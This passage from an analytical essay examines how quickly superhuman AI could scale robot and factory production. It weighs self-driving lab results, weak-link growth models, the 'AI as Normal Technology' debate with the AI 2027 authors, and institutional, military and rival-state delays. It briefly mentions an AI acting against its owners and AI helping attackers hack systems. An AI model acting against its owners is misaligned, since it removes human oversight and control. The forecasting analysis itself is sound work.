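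He thinks the share is small in biology because researchers waste so much time between ideas. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Robot makers probably waste less time this way, because the gears and motors are familiar and they already know they need more of them.

Amodei also thinks limits loosen over time as AI finds ways around them. For example, a new laboratory method might replace an animal experiment. Astral Codex Ten similarly expects superintelligences to start with automated laboratories, 3D printers and robot workers, because these would speed up everything that came later. If so, the second premise is most accurate in the first year or two, before the new tools exist. The shortest forecasts depend on it being false during that period.

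One writer in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that nobody can be confident there is no way to speed up or get round Amodei's bottlenecks. This is a fair point about the long run, but a forecast of a few months requires the AI to get round nearly all of them quickly, which is less likely.

### What laboratories have measured

Self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm chooses each experiment and robots carry it out, provide some evidence on the second premise. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that compared such systems with another way of choosing experiments. In the median study, the system reached the same result with a sixth as many experiments, and the reduction ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. It tended to be larger when researchers had more variables to adjust.

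Most of these comparisons were with experiments chosen at random, which is a low bar. In one of the few that used human experts, the algorithm found the best synthesis temperature in 10 trials, while the experts needed 13 or 14. In another, 50 chemists got yields 15% higher than the algorithm's over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. Only 7 of the 33 savings that Adesiji and colleagues list came from physically running both sets of experiments, and the others used old data or computer models. All 33 count experiments, so they don't measure how much calendar time anyone saved.

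*The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a catalyst search in which a team led by the chemist Ted Sargent used robots to make metal alloys and tested 30 catalysts side by side in two hours. The team took 5 weeks to find a record-breaking catalyst for making propylene, against an estimated 60 weeks by conventional methods. That is a twelvefold speedup, close to Amodei's guess, although nobody ran the conventional search to check the estimate. Human experts also played a large part, because the team built their knowledge into the algorithm's choices.

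OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried something closer to an AI scientist. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the language model GPT-5 designed experiments on making protein without living cells, an automated laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. The cost per gram fell to 40% below that of the best earlier method, and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%. R&D World reports that this took 36,000 reactions over six months, or about 200 a day, and brought the cost to $422 per gram for a fluorescent protein that laboratories use as a standard test.

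OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science, and autonomous laboratories as a way to remove it. But lower cost doesn't mean faster work, and six months is a long time in a scenario where a whole industry converts in that period. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable and the limitations significant.

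These experiments suit automation unusually well because each one is small, cheap and quick, and a robot can run dozens at once. A robot production line has a few large machines, and a trial batch uses all of them, so trials can't run in parallel. The laboratory results show that AI can greatly reduce the number of trials, and that running trials in parallel saves a lot of time when each takes hours. They are weaker evidence that the gain would be the same when each trial takes months.

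Learning more from each trial would also give only a one-time gain. If superhuman engineers learned as much from a million robots as human engineers learn from ten million, the gain would be equivalent to about 3.3 doublings of production on an experience curve. If cost halves every three doublings, that would cut the cost of a robot by a little more than half. After that, costs would fall at the same rate per doubling as before.

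### The hardest task to automate

Economists have a version of the objection that covers the whole economy. In a weak-link model, production needs many different tasks, and doing one of them extremely well can't make up for doing another badly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed:

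output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of national income now paid for those tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When σ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, and when it is one or above, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, if AI took over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of national income, output would rise by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.5 it would rise by half, and with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple.

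The calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. Suppose they all moved to physical jobs and were as good at them as the people already there. If physical workers and machines each account for a third of income, and the number of physical workers doubles while the number of machines stays the same, then

output after ÷ output before = (⅓ × 2^(−7/3) + ⅓)^(−3/7) ≈ 1.48

The gain more than doubles, to 48%. If the number of machines doubled too, output would be about 2.4 times as high. So freed workers could fill much of the gap once trained and equipped.

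Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which people always have to do 5% of the tasks. Infinite productivity in the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold. Moving every worker into the remaining tasks could multiply that by up to 20, which is the source of Binder's twentyfold figure for one task in 20. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year. Under either limit, output could still grow more than enough to build a robot army.

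In their full model, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth nears 10% by 2040 and output becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

These dates deserve little weight in a forecast of the buildout lag. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate past automation and don't assume that superhuman AI arrives in a particular year. They call their numbers preliminary and measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. If the true rate of automation were half their estimate, their lower bound on how fast machines have been gaining on people in American business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

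Other writers dispute that progress will be this slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, partly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and it questions the fixed list of tasks in Jones's model. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. The two sides mostly agree on what happens once machines can do everything, but they disagree about how long the last few tasks will take to automate.

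The most important weak links for robots are in their own supply chain. A humanoid can't walk without its reducer gears, however cheap its software is, so σ for reducers is close to zero.

Attacks are less exposed to this problem. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because an attacker has to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack a financial system or a virology laboratory without factories or robots.

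### Which forecasts depend on hurrying it

The objection is strongest against forecasts measured in months. If one round of building, testing and correcting a robot took a month, the half-year of factory conversion in *AI 2027* would leave time for about six rounds, and nobody could have tested whether a robot lasts a year. The monthly doubling in romeo's story would leave time for one round per doubling, and Forethought's eventual weekly doubling would not leave time for even one. Production could grow that fast only if the design were already finished.

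A one-year doubling time falls in the middle. Binder includes construction delays in his four to five years for a first doubling, but he starts from robots that already work and last as long as he assumes. Based on the elbow motor calculation, making a new robot durable could add between four months and two and a half years before the first doubling begins, though some of this time would overlap with building the factories.

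Denain and Rivière's three-year forecast and the LessWrong scenario, which runs to 2040, already allow for most of the objection. The first assumes human engineers, and the second gives robots years to learn. Someone who accepted both of the sceptics' premises would have little reason to move either forecast by more than a few years.

Small attack drones are the main case where a forecast of months remains plausible despite this objection. They don't have to last long, a test flight takes minutes, and thousands can fly at once.

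## The objection that institutions set the pace

Even if factories could produce small attack drones within months, somebody would still have to order them, pay for them, license the plant and let soldiers use them. Sceptics argue that how fast people use a new capability depends on laws, buyers, owners, workers and voters, and that this would still be true when a superhuman AI first appeared. The Marines waited 21 months for a decision on their request for MRAPs, although several companies could already make them.

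### Invention, application and adoption

The main statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal because they expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, even if its abilities improve very quickly.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. Better models speed up invention and some kinds of innovation, but a hospital or a ministry still has to reorganise itself to use the new products.

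The electric factory is the most relevant example for a forecast about robots. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity still hardly showed in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole plants around the production line, which took experiments across many industries and new ways of hiring and training. A robot plant on an empty site could avoid some of this because, unlike a converted car plant, it has no old layout to undo.

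Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics. One reason is that a complicated model can pass its tests and then fail in use. The health-records company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in tests but didn't help with patients who hadn't yet been diagnosed.

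Self-driving cars took more than two decades for a related reason. Each improvement let engineers collect data in more realistic traffic, but safety limited each expansion of the trial. A robot maker would face the same problem. If a regulator wanted to be 95% confident that a new robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours of work, the maker would need about 3 million hours without one. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take five months to reach that total. Ten thousand would take 15 days, but the regulator would have to let all of them work around people before they were proven safe.

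Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own, so their essay gives no direct evidence about how fast an army would adopt robots. In 2026 they noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption. Institutions would therefore delay a government's robot programme more than they would delay a terrorist group or an AI acting against its owners.

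### The exchange with the *AI 2027* team

Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest set the pace. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospitals. In another, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. In one survey, 51% of government employees already used AI at least several times a week.

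This is a good reply for software that a doctor can open on a phone. A company building a robot plant can't bypass institutions in the same way, because it has to buy the building, connect the power and hire the staff. Alexander and his colleagues concede that industrial uses face more barriers, especially those that require building robots and refitting factories. They think these barriers can be overcome, partly because AI would help with the bureaucracy.

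They also point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades because today's AI learns poorly from data. That answers only part of the objection, because even if a superhuman learner mastered a job in a day, the regulator in the invented case would still want the 3 million hours.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor responded in AI as Normal Technology that Alexander had mostly talked past them. He treats AI's ability to improve itself as a central question. They don't, because the limits they describe lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also say their view is as much a prescription as a prediction, since they want societies to keep some of these limits. That makes their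 view a less reliable guide to a crisis, when a frightened government might drop limits it had chosen to keep.

The two teams then wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the results won't be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect strong AGI that soon, because they think it would have to emerge from a long feedback loop with the real world.

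Most forecasts of the buildout lag start at or after strong AGI, so the two teams disagree mainly about when to start counting. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how long institutions would delay a superintelligence, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They also warn that mixing the two views can produce an inconsistent position, and that if their own view is wrong, it is probably entirely wrong. Averaging a lag of months with one of decades would therefore misrepresent both sides.

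Narayanan (2026) restated the position in July in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself recursively. In the autumn, he restated it in response to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI now leads. He pointed to programming, where AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. On the other side, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

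Even if AI 2027 is right about when superintelligence will arrive, the superintelligence would still have to deal with planning offices, shareholders and voters. The fast forecasts depend on several such groups agreeing quickly.

### Zones, money and plants

The special economic zones in *AI 2027* need a government willing to waive its own rules. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a zone could be a stretch of desert, or at first a few blocks of Detroit around existing car factories. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) notes that many politicians already want AI to move faster, sharing the impatience of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the pace of adoption "surprisingly slow". Binder adds that if one American state's regulations kept robots out, the factories would move to a neighboring state.

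Waiving rules in a zone doesn't provide what the zone needs from outside, such as electricity. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in 2026. A similar pause could delay new robot plants, though not converted car plants.

Voters could also object. Dawn reported in March 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of technology, was spending $8 million on "Protect What's Human" advertisements in five states, including Michigan, home of the Detroit plants. In November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. These are calls for laws, and critics of the institute say its approach would cede ground to China.

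Slow government can also lead to sudden action. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that Washington's slowness makes extraordinary measures look appealing, including emergency declarations that bypass normal lawmaking. They worry about emergency limits on AI companies, but a president could use the same powers to create a zone.

Money is probably the easiest condition to meet. Astral Codex Ten expects investors to be eager to fund a superintelligence, and points out that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined. A million robots a month would be expensive for private investors, but an arms race would bring in government money as well.

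A high price would persuade many factory owners to sell, but not immediately. Buying a listed company usually takes months, because the board has to agree, shareholders have to vote and competition authorities may examine the deal. Owners who believed the forecasts might also hold out, expecting a plant that could make robots to keep rising in value. A car maker could avoid a sale by making robots under contract or, like Tesla, converting its own plant. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts buying and converting plants in the same month. That is plausible for a few plants with willing owners, but less so for a tenth of the country's car plants.

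### Workers and soldiers

The factory workers in *AI 2027* take instructions from an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect nearly the reverse, that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI. Doctors and lawyers have been quick to ask AI for advice, but they can ignore it, whereas an assembly-line worker would have less choice about following an AI's instructions.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how people may not want a system tested on them while its bugs are being fixed. Workers also hold much of the knowledge that the AI would need, because organisations leave a lot of it unwritten, and workers who expect robots to replace them have little reason to share it. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and limits on port automation were among their main demands.

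The first robot plants wouldn't need everyone's consent, however. Most of the jobs wouldn't require advanced skills, so good pay could probably attract enough volunteers. Resistance would matter more among workers who are hard to replace, such as toolmakers and gear factory staff.

The armed forces would then have to decide how much to let the machines do by themselves. They have moved quickly to buy AI software. In 2025 the Pentagon signed $800 million of contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year before the equivalent event in *AI 2027*. Zvi's *AI #195* also lists a partnership between OpenAI and NATO. But in the joint statement, both teams say that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required human judgement over the use of force but did not ban such weapons.

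An army could deploy robots long before it let them fire without human approval. Requiring approval would slow the robots in combat, and an enemy could cut them off from their supervisors by jamming radio links, so commanders at war would be tempted to drop the requirement. But the requirement would add little to the lag if the lag is measured only until units have the robots. Training those units and writing doctrine for them would probably add more time.

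### A rival that does not strike first

The scenarios also depend on the rival power leaving the data centres and factories alone. Astral Codex Ten compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb. Before the Soviet Union had the bomb, von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the country and win outright, but American leaders refused. That is only one case of restraint, and the United States was already ahead. In the scenarios, the side tempted to strike is behind and may believe it is about to lose for good.

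Countries have used force to stop weapons programmes, and Kapoor and Narayanan count military confrontation among the harms of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. A strike on American or Chinese factories would be far more dangerous, because either country could respond with nuclear weapons. This makes an open attack less likely, even on a plant that satellites can easily find.

A rival could also slow the buildout by withholding parts. If China refused to sell magnets and precision gears, an American programme would have to build its own suppliers first. The fast scenarios therefore depend on rivals continuing to trade as well as not attacking.

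### How long governments and laboratories held back in 2026

Governments have sometimes acted much faster than the comparison with air traffic control suggests. Binder notes that the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release. The controls were temporary, so the case shows that a government can restrict a model quickly, but not that it will keep the restriction in place.

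The companies' own pauses were short too. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. By November, according to Zvi, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic and Google had also released new models.

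These pauses affected software, so similar ones would delay superhuman AI rather than lengthen the buildout that follows. They show that companies will slow down after something goes wrong, but usually only for weeks. Factories might take longer to stop and restart, since a pause would also idle their suppliers and could send construction crews to other jobs.

### Would competition and AI advice remove the delays?

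Forecasters who expect a fast buildout reply that cautious countries would fall behind their rivals. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which full automation makes an economy grow by 50% a year and half-hearted automation by 25%, and calls a delay of more than a year or so "slow-motion national suicide". At those rates, the cautious country would produce 17% less than its rival after one year and 60% less after five. It could survive the loss from a year of caution, but a decade would be ruinous. The pressure to automate would be greater if output doubled every few months.

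Recklessness can also be a competitive disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead. Cruise, which expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and later shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after safety problems. Regulators contributed to this outcome because they could take away a licence. Nobody has that power over two rival states, so the example applies better to household robots than to weapons.

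The AI Futures Project also expects a superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. AI could certainly prepare paperwork quickly, but other delays would remain. Suppose a factory permit takes 24 months, with 12 spent on writing and checking documents, 6 on a public comment period set by law and 6 on a court challenge. If AI made the document work instant, the permit would still take a year. To shorten that, the AI would have to persuade legislators to change the law and opponents not to sue, and those opponents could use AI to write their own objections. Heavy use of AI can also overload institutions. Zvi describes a week of outages caused by AI overloading systems or urgent patches crashing them.

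Binder argues that AI workers would spread more like skilled labourers arriving in an economy than like cars or trains, and that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the comparison of adoption speeds. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But in August 2024 generative AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, though use has grown since. A skilled labourer needs a workplace, tools and sometimes a licence, so Binder's analogy works better for an AI joining an existing team than for one that needs a new factory.

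### Delay and prevention

Binder replies more broadly that slow adoption and regulation would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. To stop it for good, countries would have to keep every other country from building or importing the robots.

This argument is strong as applied to permanent prevention, but a coalition might hold out longer than Binder suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan think that limits on the spread of AI models would erode because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Robots do have a physical bottleneck, since a small, permissive country would have to import gears, magnets, chips and machine tools from a few industrial powers. If those powers agreed to withhold them, the country might need many years to make its own, although the agreement would last only as long as none of them defected.

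Whether a delay of a few years matters depends on the question. It makes little difference to how large the world economy is by the end of the century, but by Binder's own reasoning about head starts, it could decide who is ahead in the meantime. What counts is the head start in factories:

head start in factories = head start in AI + rival's delay − leader's delay

If the leader has a two-year head start in AI, and both economies begin at the same size and double every year once their factories open, the result is:

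| Leader's institutional delay | Rival's institutional delay | Head start in factories | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 years | Leader makes 4 times as much |
| 3 years | 3 years | 2 years | Leader makes 4 times as much |
| 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | Leader makes twice as much |
| 3 years | 1 year | None | Equal |
| 3 years | None | Rival is 1 year ahead | Rival makes twice as much |

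A delay that both countries share doesn't change the table, but in practice it would give the rival time to catch up in AI. The differences between their institutions matter more as the lead shrinks. Kapoor and Narayanan think other states can match the best models within months.

Suppose the United States were six months ahead of China in AI, and new plants took nine months to build in China and two years in the United States, in line with Denain and Rivière's estimates. China's first plants would open 15 months after the American breakthrough and the American ones after 24, so China would be making about 70% more robots. If the United States instead converted car plants in eight months, it would open first and make about 50% more robots than China. Both figures assume that the two countries start with equally large robot industries, which favors the United States.
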